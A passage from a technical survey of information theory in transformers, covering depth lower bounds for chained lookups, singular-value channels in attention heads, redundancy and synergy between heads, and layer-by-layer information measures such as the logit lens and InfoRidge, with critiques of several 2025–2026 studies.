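where $s_j$ is the attention score of token $j$ and $v_j$ its value vector. Both sums split up by segment. A player with an earlier segment therefore only has to send its own share of each sum, which is $d$ numbers for the top and one for the bottom. With $H$ heads and $p$ bits per number, that makes $H(d+1)p$ bits for each token that receives the message, and Chen and colleagues round this up to $2Hdp$. For one layer of GPT-2 small at 16 bits it is 12,480 bits, whether the earlier segment has ten tokens or a million.

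Each attention layer is one round of messages. Feed-forward layers add no communication, since players may do any computation on what they already hold, so the result covers feed-forward layers of unlimited power. Players with later segments can send everything they have to players with earlier ones, without it counting toward the communication total, and get a limited reply. The earlier players must then forget what they received, because a token's vector in a decoder-only model cannot depend on the tokens after it.

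The task is a chain of $L$ lookups. The prompt contains $L$ tables, then a starting value, then a final token with some further indices. The model looks up the starting value in one table, uses the result and one of the indices to look up an entry in the next table, and so on. The tables stand in reverse order, so the one needed last comes first, and the vectors in it cannot reflect any of the earlier lookups. A small transformer with $L+1$ layers can solve the task. Chen and colleagues prove that one with $L$ layers cannot if

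$$Hdp \le n^{2^{-4L}},$$

where $n$ is the length of the prompt in tokens.

Chen and colleagues extend the argument about equal strings. A large table has far more possible contents than there are possible messages, so many different tables must produce the same messages. Layer by layer, they construct a large set of tables that the players with later segments cannot tell apart. After $L$ rounds, the set still contains two tables that require different answers, but the last player has received identical messages for both.

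The theorem shows that at a fixed depth, the width must grow as some power of the prompt length, while one extra layer removes that need. A one-layer transformer can also solve the task in $L$ steps without this growth if it generates each intermediate result as text and reads it back. The theorem doesn't predict that any existing model will fail on any prompt that someone could give it. For a two-layer transformer with 12 heads of width 64 and 16-bit numbers, $Hdp$ is 12,288, and the theorem's condition holds only for prompts of at least $12{,}288^{256}$ tokens, or about $10^{1047}$.

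*A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) extends the proof to models that mix ordinary attention with linear attention, which omits the softmax and takes less compute. A small model with only $L-1$ ordinary attention layers cannot do $L$ lookups, even if $2^{3L^2}$ linear layers follow each one. All of these arguments depend on numbers having limited precision, because a number with unlimited digits could carry a whole table in one message. *Indexing* (2026) describes the corresponding question for multi-layer transformers with unlimited precision as open.

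### Finding a head's channels in its weights

The bounds so far treat a head's coordinates as interchangeable. To find the directions that a head actually uses, researchers apply the singular value decomposition to its weights. For the product that determines what a head of width 64 moves, it gives

$$W_OW_V = \sum_{i=1}^{64}\omega_i\,o_i v_i^\top.$$

Each term takes the part of the input that lies along the direction $v_i$, multiplies it by the singular value $\omega_i\ge0$, and writes the result along $o_i$. The input directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions. The number of non-zero terms is the rank. In GPT-2 small this product is a 768-by-768 matrix, but its rank is at most 64 because the input has to pass through the head's 64 coordinates.

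*Talking Heads* applied this to GPT-2 small's known circuit for indirect object identification, the task with Mary and John. The circuit's "inhibition" heads reduce a later "mover" head's attention to the repeated name. Comparing two heads' complete weight matrices did not reliably distinguish pairs known to interact from random ones, but comparing single terms worked much better. In one layer 8 inhibition head, one of the 64 terms matched the mover head's input at five standard deviations above the average of the others. Deleting the best-matching term from one inhibition head usually weakened the mover head's preference for the right name by 7–14%.

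Replacing an inhibition head's output with a chosen point on that one line had a clearer effect. Points on one side made the mover head avoid the first name in the sentence, and points on the other side made it avoid the second. This happened whatever the names were, so the line carries a name's position rather than the name itself.

Selecting from a longer list takes more than one line. In another test, the prompt names several objects and then repeats all but one, and the model has to supply the missing one. Moving along a single line could steer the mover head to little more than the first or last object. Three lines together formed a three-dimensional space with a separate region for each object, though the regions began to break up at around nine or ten objects. Setting the three coordinates to a point in the correct object's region raised accuracy with three objects from 64% to 86%.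 The channel can therefore control the answer, but the experimenters had to supply the correct position themselves. They also relied on an already well-studied circuit and found no comparable low-dimensional channel where one head affects another's keys.

Singular vectors are always perpendicular to one another, but the features a model represents need not be, so it is not obvious why the two should line up. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, examined this in a toy model whose features they could observe directly. They trained a head to attend to a token whenever one feature was present in the query token and another in the key token. The product $W_Q^\top W_K$ ended up with one large singular value, and the two corresponding singular vectors pointed along those two features. With 20 pairs of features, all of them lined up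 with singular vectors, because training had also made the relevant features nearly perpendicular.

They proved that for a single pair, the alignment is exact if the features are spread evenly over all directions, and approximate if they overlap only a little. If the features overlap more, the singular vectors are corrected versions of the features and can point in different directions. Nobody can observe the true features in GPT-2 and Pythia, so the evidence there is indirect. Franco and colleagues found that a few singular terms account for most of an attention score, as expected if alignment holds.

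Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, describe the whole head as a set of gated channels. Let $h_1$ be the vector at the position that receives information and $h_2$ the vector at the source. If $q_i$, $k_i$ and $\lambda_i$ are the singular vectors and values of $W_Q^\top W_K$, then the attention score, apart from a constant scale, and the length of the vector available for copying are

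$$\sum_i \lambda_i\,(q_i^\top h_1)(k_i^\top h_2) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sqrt{\sum_j \omega_j^2\,(v_j^\top h_2)^2}.$$

A channel opens when $h_1$ matches $q_i$ and $h_2$ matches $k_i$ for the same $i$, but the head can copy something only if $h_2$ also has a component along some $v_j$. Because of the softmax, a token that matches can still receive little attention if another token matches better.

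In one head of Llama 3.2-1B, the second pair links words for festivals to words for seasonal events, so "pumpkin" attends to an earlier "Halloween". Setting $\lambda_2$ to zero weakened this link. Another pair in the same head responds to places, which a single label for the head would miss. Cho and colleagues used a language model to label the directions, but they warn that it also produces plausible labels for random directions. The ablation is better evidence, though it concerns attention scores in selected examples.

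### Why rank is not a number of bits

Rank counts directions, while the number of bits depends on how many values a later component can distinguish along each direction and how often those values occur. In the sentence about Mary and John, one direction carries at most 1 bit, which is the choice between the first and second name. In the list task, three dimensions carry a choice among nine equally likely objects, which is $\log_2 9\approx3.2$ bits. But a single 16-bit coordinate could in principle give each of 65,536 objects its own value, so the trouble at nine or ten objects comes from how finely the mover head separates nearby points, not from a shortage of dimensions as such.

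With Gaussian noise, one direction with a signal-to-noise ratio of 4,095 has a capacity of 6 bits, the same as twelve independent directions that each have a signal-to-noise ratio of 1. A head that always attends to the same start marker sends 0 bits, even if it has full rank 64.

The rank of $W_OW_V$ limits which differences between inputs a head can pass on. In GPT-2 small, this matrix maps at least 704 of the 768 input dimensions to zero. If the vectors at a source position differ between two prompts only in those dimensions, the head copies the same vector from that position in both prompts, at any numerical precision.

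## Redundancy and synergy between attention heads

Measuring one head's capacity or listing its channels does not show how its output relates to the outputs of other heads. Information is redundant when each head provides it alone. For example, two heads may both copy the plural from "keys", in which case the second copy gives a later layer no new information. Information is synergistic when the heads provide it only together, as when two heads send bits that are useless separately but give the answer when a later layer combines them. With either redundancy or synergy, the information in all the heads together may not equal the sum of the information in each.

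### Splitting information into four parts

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, introduced partial information decomposition, which divides up what several sources reveal about a target. With two sources $X_1$ and $X_2$ and a target $Y$, the parts are the redundancy $R$, the unique information $U_1$ and $U_2$ that only one source gives, and the synergy $S$:

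$$I(Y;X_1,X_2) = R+U_1+U_2+S,$$

$$I(Y;X_1)=R+U_1, \qquad I(Y;X_2)=R+U_2.$$

Suppose the target $Y$ is whether the subject is plural, with both answers equally likely, and two heads each copy $Y$. Then $I(Y;X_1)$, $I(Y;X_2)$ and $I(Y;X_1,X_2)$ are all 1 bit. Subtracting $I(Y;X_1)$ from $I(Y;X_1,X_2)$ gives $U_2+S=0$, and since neither term can be negative, both are 0. Subtracting $I(Y;X_2)$ instead shows that $U_1$ is also 0, so the whole bit is redundant.

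As an example of synergy, suppose one head encodes whether the subject is singular or plural, another encodes the same for the verb, and the two are independent fair bits. The target is whether they disagree, which is the exclusive-or of the two bits. Neither head alone gives any information about the target, but together they determine it. The redundancy $R$ and the unique information $U_1$ and $U_2$ are therefore all 0, and the synergy $S$ is 1 bit.

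An older measure, interaction information, subtracts the two separate mutual informations from the joint one. By the equations above, the result is $S-R$. It is −1 bit for the two copies and +1 bit for the exclusive-or, but as Williams and Beer point out, it mixes redundancy and synergy. Suppose $A$, $B$ and $C$ are independent fair bits. One head sends $A$ and $B$, the other sends $A$ and $C$, and the target consists of $A$ and the exclusive-or of $B$ and $C$. Each head alone gives 1 bit about the target and together they give 2, so the interaction information is 0, even though the heads share one bit about the target and provide another only in combination.

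### Two independent bits

The decomposition has three equations and four unknowns. In the two simplest examples, requiring the parts to be nonnegative was enough to determine their values. In general, the equations can be solved only after defining one of the parts, and researchers disagree about how to define it.

Williams and Beer defined redundancy. For each value $y$ of the target, their rule computes how much each source reveals about that value, takes the smaller amount, and averages over the values:

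$$I_{\min} = \sum_y p(y)\,\min_i D\big(p(x_i\mid y)\,\|\,p(x_i)\big).$$

The minimum-mutual-information rule is simpler and just takes the smaller of the two averages:

$$R = \min\{I(Y;X_1),\,I(Y;X_2)\}.$$

If one head sends the number of the subject and another sends the tense of the verb, again as independent fair bits, and the target is the pair, we would expect each head to have 1 bit of unique information and the redundancy to be 0. Both rules instead give 1 bit of redundancy, which forces the unique information to 0 and the synergy to 1 bit. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (Harder, Salge and Polani, 2012) uses two independent bits as a counterexample to Williams and Beer's rule, which compares how much the sources reveal but not whether they reveal the same thing. The paper proposes that a good measure should satisfy the identity property, meaning that when the target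 is the pair of sources, the redundancy must equal $I(X_1;X_2)$, which here is 0.

The minimum-mutual-information rule can't have this property, because it depends only on how much information each head gives alone and how much the two give together. These amounts are the same in the example with $A$, $B$ and $C$, where each head gave 1 bit and the two together gave 2. The natural answer there was one redundant bit and one synergistic bit, and the rule must give the same answer in both cases.

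Nils Bertschinger and colleagues proposed a definition that tells them apart. Halder, Zhang and Dutta (2026), in *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, use it to find repetitive steps in a model's written reasoning. It considers every joint distribution $Q$ that keeps the relation between each single source and the target as it is, and sets

$$U_1 = \min_Q I_Q(Y;X_1\mid X_2).$$

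$U_1$ is the information $X_1$ adds to $X_2$ under the least favourable permitted distribution $Q$. When the target is the pair of bits, the target determines both sources, so the only permitted $Q$ is the true distribution and $U_1$ is 1 bit. In the other example, there is a permitted $Q$ in which $B$ and $C$ are unrelated to the target. The first head then adds nothing to the second, so $U_1$ is 0 and the redundancy is 1 bit.

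*Reconsidering unique information* (2014) proves that, with three or more sources, no definition of redundancy can satisfy both Williams and Beer's axioms and the identity property while keeping every part non-negative. In one example, the sources are two independent bits and their exclusive-or, and the target is all three together, which contains 2 bits of information. By the identity property, any two of the single bits have no redundancy. But each bit has 1 bit of redundancy with the other two taken together, because those two determine it. These are three separate parts of 1 bit each, but the total is only 2 bits, so another part would have to be negative.

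Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, conclude that researchers have to choose a redundancy rule to suit the problem, and recommend repeating the analysis with a second rule. They describe the minimum-mutual-information rule as standard for Gaussian variables and as an upper bound on redundancy elsewhere. This rule can give positive redundancy for independent sources, which may be defensible because redundancy can come from how the target depends on the sources as well as from correlation between them.

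### The synergistic core

Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, applied a version of this decomposition to attention heads in Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models. They also applied it to DeepSeek V2 Lite, where they analysed experts (alternative feed-forward networks, of which the model uses only a few for each token). They gave each model 60 prompts in six categories, which ranged from correcting grammar to inventing a sport for Mars, and had it generate 100 tokens in response to each. At every generated token $t$, they recorded the length of each head's output vector, before multiplication by the output matrix:

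$$m_i(t) = \Big\|\sum_{j\le t} a_{tj}\,W_V h_j\Big\|.$$

Each head thus became a series of 100 numbers per prompt. For every pair of heads, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues then analysed the time-delayed mutual information,

$$I\big(m_1(t),m_2(t)\,;\,m_1(t+1),m_2(t+1)\big),$$

which measures how well the two lengths at one token predict the two lengths at the next. Here the target also has two components. Integrated information decomposition therefore sorts information into redundant, unique to head 1, unique to head 2, or synergistic at both times, which gives $4\times4=16$ parts. One part, for example, is information that only head 1 has at time $t$ and that both heads have at $t+1$. The study uses just two of the sixteen: persistent redundancy, which is redundant at both times, and persistent synergy, which is synergistic at both.

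To score a head, they averaged each quantity over all the pairs that include it. They then ranked the heads by synergy and by redundancy, and subtracted each head's redundancy rank from its synergy rank. Averaged by layer, this difference was highest in the middle layers of every model family. They call these layers a "synergistic core". Andrea Luppi and colleagues had earlier used the same method on human brain activity and found more synergy in regions associated with complex thought than in sensory and motor regions.

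The pattern is learned. The earliest public training snapshots of Pythia-1B showed no order by depth, and the peak in the middle layers emerged gradually.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also removed heads one after another, either starting with the most synergistic or in random order, and measured the KL divergence between the next-token predictions of the intact and damaged models. Both models received the text that the intact one had generated, so early differences could not build up. Removing the most synergistic heads first changed the predictions more than random removal. In a separate test, they added Gaussian noise to the weights of a quarter of the heads and measured accuracy on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Accuracy fell most when the noise was in the most synergistic heads and least when it was in the most redundant ones.

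A final experiment trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B further while updating only half of its heads: the most synergistic half, the most redundant half or a random half. With reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers to training problems, updating the synergistic half gave the best accuracy on MATH. Over five runs per condition, the effect size (Hedges' $g$) was about 1.4 compared with the random half and 5.0 compared with the redundant half. Hedges' $g$ is the difference between two averages divided by the spread within the groups, here the spread between repeated training runs. A value of 5.0 means that the groups hardly overlap, but the gain in accuracy is not necessarily large. If the spread were 0.3 percentage points, the gain would be about 1.5 points.

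With supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate worked solutions, the three conditions did not differ significantly. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues explain this with earlier evidence that supervised fine-tuning encourages memorisation, which any part of the network might do equally well, while reinforcement learning encourages generalisation. The two kinds of training also used different datasets, so the difference in results may have other causes.

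### What the lengths leave out

The length of a vector does not indicate its direction. A head that adds $v$ for a singular subject and $-v$ for a plural one sends a full bit, but its output length never changes. Length does reflect some useful behaviour, such as when a head switches its attention between a noun and a start marker whose value vector is near zero. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that using length is a simplification.

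Time-delayed mutual information between heads also has an unusual target, since it measures only how well the heads' output lengths predict their own next lengths. The target in the grammar example was a property of the sentence, and Halder and colleagues use the final answer to a problem. Two heads could jointly determine whether a verb agrees with its subject without showing any synergy in predicting their next output lengths.

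Ranks don't preserve the size of the differences between heads. Three heads with synergies of 0.010, 0.011 and 0.012 bits get the same ranks as three with 0.01, 0.1 and 1 bit. To compare models, the study also rescaled the layer averages so that the lowest in each model became 0 and the highest became 1. A clear peak in the middle layers could therefore reflect only a small difference in synergy, and the Pythia curves show how the relative order of the layers changed during training but not whether synergy increased.

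The choice of redundancy rule may matter most. The study's methods section gives Williams and Beer's formula, but according to Riedl and Rosas, the second of whom also worked on the study, the analysis used minimum mutual information. Under that rule, persistent redundancy is the smallest of four numbers, each of which measures how well the length of one head's output predicts the next length of its own output or the other head's:

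$$\min_{i,j}\, I\big(m_i(t)\,;\,m_j(t+1)\big).$$

Suppose two heads have output lengths that are independent of each other, and each length has a correlation of 0.5 with its own next value. For Gaussian variables, each length then carries 0.21 bit about its own next value and none about the other head's. The formulas for the sixteen parts give a persistent synergy of 0.42 bit, which is the entire time-delayed mutual information, and a persistent redundancy of 0. Four of the other parts are negative, which keeps the total correct. The natural description would be 0.21 bit of unique information for each head, because the heads don't interact. This is the same problem as with the two independent bits, now across time. If the two lengths are instead always identical, the persistent redundancy is 0.21 bit and the persistent synergy is 0.

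A head can get a high synergy rank just because its output length varies independently of those of other heads. If training made the middle heads less alike, that would be evidence that they specialise, not that they combine their information.

The interventions are the best evidence against all these objections, because a ranking unrelated to what heads do would be unlikely to identify, in several models, the heads whose removal changes the output most. But they do not establish that synergy makes these heads important. A head unlike any other is harder to replace, so removing it would do more damage even if it never combined its information with another head's. Depth could also explain the result, because the most synergistic heads are mostly in the middle layers, while the randomly chosen heads come from all layers. Comparing heads of high and low rank within the same layer would help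 separate these explanations.

Riedl and Rosas accept that the core is causally important, but they recommend comparing scores from this type of analysis with scores from time series shuffled in blocks, partly because estimation errors tend to inflate synergy. This comparison would expose the problem with independent heads, because shuffling each series separately in long blocks would keep most of its correlation with its own next value, so the 0.42 bit would hardly change.

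### Heads during mathematical reasoning

In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, a different group (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applied the same method to longer pieces of reasoning. They recorded output lengths while models answered ten questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They calculated persistent synergy and redundancy for each pair of heads with a delay of one token, and subtracted the amounts themselves, not their ranks. They call heads with a positive difference "composition-oriented" and those with a negative one "preservation-oriented".

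In Qwen3-8B, composition-oriented heads were again concentrated in the middle layers. The pattern was less regular in other models. The region began earlier in Qwen3-4B, the two kinds of head alternated through the intermediate layers in Llama-3.1-8B, and the region was broad and noisy in Gemma-3-12B. The result also depended on the components measured. Synergy rose gradually with depth when measured from the output lengths of feed-forward layers alone, and adding the attention output made the peak in the middle sharper.

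Zhang and colleagues then removed heads cumulatively and tested the models on GSM8K. In Gemma, accuracy fell fastest when they removed composition-oriented heads first, more slowly when they removed heads in random order, and most slowly when they removed preservation-oriented heads first. They report the same trend in three Qwen3 models and Llama. They excluded the first and last layers from this test, so those layers cannot explain the difference, although other effects of depth still could.

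They also estimated every mutual information as if the lengths were Gaussian, an approach that uses only variances and correlations. It cannot detect the exclusive-or, the standard example of heads whose information is useful only in combination. If two signals are each +1 or −1 and the target is their product, which is equivalent to the exclusive-or, neither signal correlates with the target. The Gaussian estimate of the synergy is then 0 bits, although the true value is 1 bit. The synergy in this study must therefore come from linear relations between lengths.

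An experiment that does not use the decomposition gives stronger evidence that the middle layers combine information. Zhang and colleagues wrote word sequences that follow patterns such as ABBA ("cat dog dog cat", "oil pig pig oil"). They trained a classifier on one set of words to recognise the pattern from what a single layer adds to the residual stream, then tested it on another set with no words in common. The classifier transferred best in the middle layers. No single word reveals whether a sequence is ABBA or ABAB, so these layers must add something that depends on several words together. The experiment doesn't show which heads are responsible.

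### Groups of three heads

Comparing heads in pairs can miss synergy among three or more heads. If three heads send independent fair bits and the target is 1 when an odd number of the bits are 1, then any two heads give no information about the target, but all three determine it. A complete decomposition would find this synergy, but it has 18 parts for three sources, 166 for four, 7,579 for five and more than 7.8 million for six. Riedl and Rosas regard it as intractable for six or more sources, and even GPT-2 small has 144 heads.

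Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, computes a single number, the "Harsanyi dividend", for each group of three heads. The theory treats heads as players in a game, each minimising a quantity called free energy. Every group of heads has an energy, and its dividend is the part of that energy that its smaller subgroups do not account for. To make the dividend computable, Bouchaffra assumes that heads are deterministic and that all their outputs are equally likely in advance, and replaces each row of attention weights with the position of its largest weight. Apart from a constant for each head, a group's energy then depends only on the joint entropy of these positions.

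Under this approximation, the dividend of a pair is the mutual information between two heads, which can never be negative. For three heads, it is the interaction information, with one head as the target and the other two as sources, so it gives only the difference $S-R$. The calculation does not use the value vectors. The paper's main text equates energy with entropy, but the derivation in its appendix gives minus the entropy. Only the appendix version makes the dividend of a pair equal to the mutual information.

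Bouchaffra computed dividends for groups of three heads in GPT-2, BERT and the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama, using 500 GSM8K examples. Every dividend was negative, including −5.403 for heads 0, 1 and 2 in the first layer of GPT-2. Bouchaffra interprets this as redundancy among the heads in each group.

The size of the numbers suggests a simpler explanation. With 500 examples, no estimated entropy can exceed $\ln 500$, or 6.215 nats, and almost every pair in BERT's first layer has a mutual information of 6.215. This is what one would expect if each head's attention pattern is different for every example. Each head then identifies the example by itself, and interaction information for any three heads is

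$$-3\ln 500 + 3\ln 500 - \ln 500 = -6.215,$$

whatever the heads do. If one of the three has a lower entropy of 5.403 and the other two are at the maximum, the result is −5.403, which matches the GPT-2 example. The negative values therefore probably come from the determinism problem and the small sample. An untrained network would give the same result if its attention patterns also differed between examples.

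Bouchaffra also used the theory to choose heads for removal. A head's importance is its own entropy plus half the sum of its mutual information with each other head in the layer. If the other heads all have maximum entropy, this score is proportional to the head's own entropy, so the method first removes the heads whose attention varies least between examples. These would include heads that always attend to the first token, many of which Sok and colleagues could remove with little loss of performance.

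Removing the lowest-scoring 20% of heads in GPT-2 raised perplexity on GSM8K from 28.4 to 33.4, compared with about 38.0 for random removal, and increased processing speed by 22%. When Bouchaffra removed fewer than about 12% of heads, random removal sometimes did better. The theory bounds how much such pruning can raise the free energy of the game, but not how much it can raise perplexity.

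## Information in the residual stream from layer to layer

Attention heads and feed-forward layers all write to the residual stream, so many researchers measure the stream after each block. They often call the result the "information at a layer", but the phrase can mean any of four quantities, and one can rise while another falls.

In the earlier example of eight equally likely prompts of the form "The ... of the cabinet", suppose the next word is always "is" or "are", whichever agrees with the subject. Suppose also that converting the vector at "cabinet" after block 5 directly into a prediction gives the right verb a probability of 0.9 and the wrong one 0.1.

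| Quantity | What is random | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the decoded prediction | The next token, drawn from the decoded probabilities for one prompt | 0.47 bit |
| Mutual information with the target token | The prompt and the token that actually follows it | 1 bit |
| Mutual information between adjacent layers | The prompt, which determines both vectors | 3 bits |
| Entropy of the set of representations | The prompt, which determines the vector | 3 bits |

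Of these four quantities, only the entropy of the decoded prediction can be computed for a single prompt. The other three need a distribution over prompts. In exact arithmetic, none of those three changes after the first attention layer, because from then on the residual stream vector identifies the prompt. Researchers therefore estimate them with methods of limited precision, and how the estimates vary with depth depends on the method.

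### Gaining and losing information at one position

Some studies report that information rises with depth. This can be consistent with the data processing inequality, because the inequality applies to the vectors at all positions together, and most studies measure only the vector at the last position.

A two-token example shows the difference. Let the text be "key still" or "keys still", with equal probability, and let the target be "is" or "are". Each vector has one coordinate for grammatical number, which is −1 for singular, +1 for plural and 0 when the vector has no number information.

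| Stage | Bits about the target at the noun | Bits at "still" | Bits at both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Block 1 copies the number to "still" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Block 2 subtracts it from "still" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Block 3 copies it again | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Attention increases the information at "still" by copying it from the noun, but the two vectors together never hold more than the original bit. The prediction after "still" uses only the vector at "still", so a model that ended after block 2 could only guess the verb, even though the noun's vector would contain the information needed to choose it.

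The subtraction in block 2 is unrealistically exact. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different prompts almost always give different vectors at the last position, so in a real model the true information at that position hardly ever falls. If block 2 removed only 99% of the number, the coordinate would be ±0.01 and would still hold the full bit, but an estimator that ignores small differences would measure a loss. A measured fall at one position usually means the information has become harder to extract.

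Averaging the vectors over all positions does not restore the inequality either, because one layer's average is not a function of the previous layer's average. To address this, Zhang, Dong and Xu (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Structure in Large Language Models*, assume that, given one layer's average, the averages just before and just after it share almost no further information. They conclude that information about the text can barely rise with depth, but the assumption is too weak to support this. Without position vectors, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have the same average embedding, because the average doesn't record word order. Attention in block 1 can make the two averages differ. If all later averages preserve both the words and their order, the assumption holds exactly, yet information about the text has risen by 1 bit.

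Zhang and colleagues used proxies, such as the similarity of adjacent layers and the accuracy of grammatical probes, to look for abrupt changes in mutual information. They found two such changes in each of eight Llama and Qwen models, but in Llama-2-7B the 95% interval for the position of each change spanned 22 of the 32 layers.

### The entropy of decoded predictions

The logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, treats an intermediate vector as if it were the final one. It applies the model's own final normalisation and unembedding matrix $W_U$ to the vector after block $\ell$:

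$$p^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h^{(\ell)})\big), \qquad H^{(\ell)} = -\sum_v p^{(\ell)}_v \log p^{(\ell)}_v.$$

The sum runs over the vocabulary. Unlike attention entropy, which describes a head's weights over positions, $H^{(\ell)}$ describes a prediction over possible next tokens.

In *Entropy-Lens*, Ali, Caso and colleagues (2026) computed this entropy after every block of 12 models with between 100 million and 9 billion parameters. They call the sequence of values an entropy profile. Averaged over 32 generated tokens, the profiles of GPT models started high and gradually fell. Those of Llama models started low, rose to a long plateau and fell near the end. Models of different sizes in the same family had similar profiles when plotted against relative depth.

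They interpret a rise in entropy as "expansion", in which the model considers more candidates for the next token, and a fall as "pruning". To support this, they counted the tokens in the smallest set with a combined probability of at least 0.6. Changes in this count had a rank correlation of 0.74 to 0.88 with changes in entropy in four models. Since the count and the entropy are both calculated from the same decoded distribution, the correlation shows that entropy summarizes that distribution well, but not that the model itself considers those candidates.

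The profiles vary with the model's task. Ali and colleagues wrote 2,400 prompts that asked models to continue a short story, count its words or find its main idea. A simple classifier that compared each profile with the most similar ones distinguished the three tasks with an AUC (a score where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect) between 94.8 and 98.4 in six models. Part of the difference between profiles may come from the answers themselves, since a number and a story differ in how predictable their tokens are.

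Another experiment removed blocks and tested accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. For each question, it skipped the blocks with the largest rises in entropy, those with the largest falls, or random ones. In the Llama models, skipping the single block with the largest rise reduced accuracy to the level of guessing. Skipping rises also reduced accuracy more than skipping falls in three of four Gemma models, but Gemma2-2B-it showed the opposite. The depth of the skipped block, rather than its rise in entropy, could explain much of the Llama result. Llama's entropy starts low and climbs to a plateau, so the largest rise is probably in an early block, whereas random skipping removes blocks at all depths. A fairer comparison would skip other early blocks.

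A sharp decoded prediction can also be wrong. If the lens gives 0.99 to "is" and 0.01 to "are" when the model's final output is "are", the entropy is only 0.08 bit, but the cross-entropy with the final output is 6.6 bits. *LLM Microscope* (2025) therefore records both. Unlike entropy alone, cross-entropy with the token that actually follows in the text, averaged over many texts, gives a lower bound on the mutual information between the vector and that token, through the variational formula given earlier.

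The choice of decoder also affects the results. Training fits the unembedding matrix to vectors from the last block, so the matrix may convert an early vector into a confident but meaningless prediction, which could be why Llama's profiles start low. *LLM Microscope* also uses the tuned lens, which adds a trained linear map and offset for each layer. *TriLens* (2026), a method for detecting false statements in a model's output, decodes the attention output, the feed-forward output and the residual stream separately. The final normalisation rescales each of these to a standard size, so a component that adds almost nothing to the stream can still yield a very sharp prediction.

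### Information about the next token

Chang, Deng and Chen (2025), in *The Generalization Ridge*, estimated how much the vector at the last position reveals about the next token. Their method, InfoRidge, scales every vector to length 1 and represents the target by its own embedding. It then builds one matrix of pairwise similarities for the vectors, $G_Z$, and one for the targets, $G_Y$. With $H$ as the matrix-based entropy of order 1, the estimate is

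$$I(Z_\ell;Y) \approx H(G_Z)+H(G_Y)-H(G_Z\circ G_Y),$$

where $\circ$ multiplies the matrices entry by entry and the result is rescaled to have trace 1. Two examples count as similar in the product only if both their vectors and their targets are similar.

They fine-tuned four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B, on tasks that included family-relation puzzles and commonsense questions. Their most controlled task was arithmetic. The model receives nine numbers that increase by a fixed step and wrap around at 13, such as 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 0, 2, 4, and has to predict the next one, here 6. Each number comes with a random one that the model should ignore. Chang and colleagues then tested GPT-2 small on sequences that wrap around at 13 and on sequences that wrap around at other values, and decoded a prediction after each layer:

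| Layer | Estimated information | Accuracy, wrapping at 13 | Accuracy, other values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.188 | 0.2% | 35.4% |
| 9 | 0.230 | 1.5% | 40.3% |
| 10 | 0.272 | 53.4% | 56.9% |
| 11 | 0.248 | 79.2% | 52.7% |
| 12 | 0.019 | 93.2% | 50.0% |

The estimate peaks at layer 10, and the researchers call this peak the "generalization ridge". In other models and tasks, the estimate also peaks before the last layer. They interpret the peak as the point where the model has the most general solution, and the fall after it as a shift towards memorising the training data.

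The last row shows that the estimate cannot be the true mutual information. If the 13 possible answers are equally likely, the answer has 3.7 bits of entropy. By Fano's inequality, which relates accuracy to information, a model that is right 93.2% of the time must have at least 3.1 of those bits in its final vector. The estimate for that layer is only 0.019. The unembedding matrix extracts information that the estimator misses.

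The geometry of the vectors is a likely reason. Suppose two equally likely answers have perpendicular embeddings, and a layer produces one fixed vector for each answer. The true information is 0.69 nat whenever the two vectors differ. With InfoRidge's standard kernel, the estimate is 0.56 nat if the vectors are perpendicular, but only 0.03 nat if their cosine similarity is 0.99, even though the unembedding matrix can still separate them by magnifying the small difference. If the final vectors in GPT-2 share a large common component, the estimate would fall in the same way.

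The overall shape stayed the same when Chang and colleagues repeated the measurement with two other kernels, on five random samples of 100 test examples, and with different fine-tuning runs. These checks make chance an unlikely explanation, but all three kernels could miss the same small differences.

Their better evidence comes from an intervention in which they froze the fine-tuned model and trained only one multiplier per block, which scaled that block's contribution to the stream. When they trained GPT-2's multipliers on sequences that wrap around at other values, accuracy on those sequences rose from 39.3% to 65.4%, and accuracy on the original ones fell from 100% to 71.8%. This gave the final blocks smaller multipliers than training on the original sequences did, which suggests that those blocks specialise in the original training task. Memorisation is plausible here, because only 156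 sequences wrap around at 13 and the 10,000 training examples repeat them with different random numbers. But the blocks could specialise without any loss of information about the answer.

### One coordinate at a time

Mutual information between adjacent layers measures how much information about one layer's vector can be recovered from the next layer's, whether or not it helps with prediction. Estimating it for whole vectors with thousands of dimensions is impractical, so Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, estimated it for each coordinate separately. They ran 1,000 short Wikipedia texts through Llama 3.1 8B and recorded the 4,096 coordinates of the last position's vector at 64 points, one before each attention and feed-forward layer. They then used kernel density estimation to estimate the mutual information between each coordinate's values at neighbouring points.

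The mutual information estimates fell sharply in the early layers, most steeply across feed-forward layers. Over the same layers, the linear correlations between neighbouring values started above 0.8 and rose. This is surprising because mutual information between Gaussian variables increases with the strength of their correlation. It equals $-\tfrac12\log_2(1-r^2)$ for correlation $r$, which is 0.74 bit at $r=0.8$ and 1.68 bits at $r=0.95$. Fernando and Guitchounts suggest that early layers have complex nonlinear relationships, which later layers replace with simpler linear ones.

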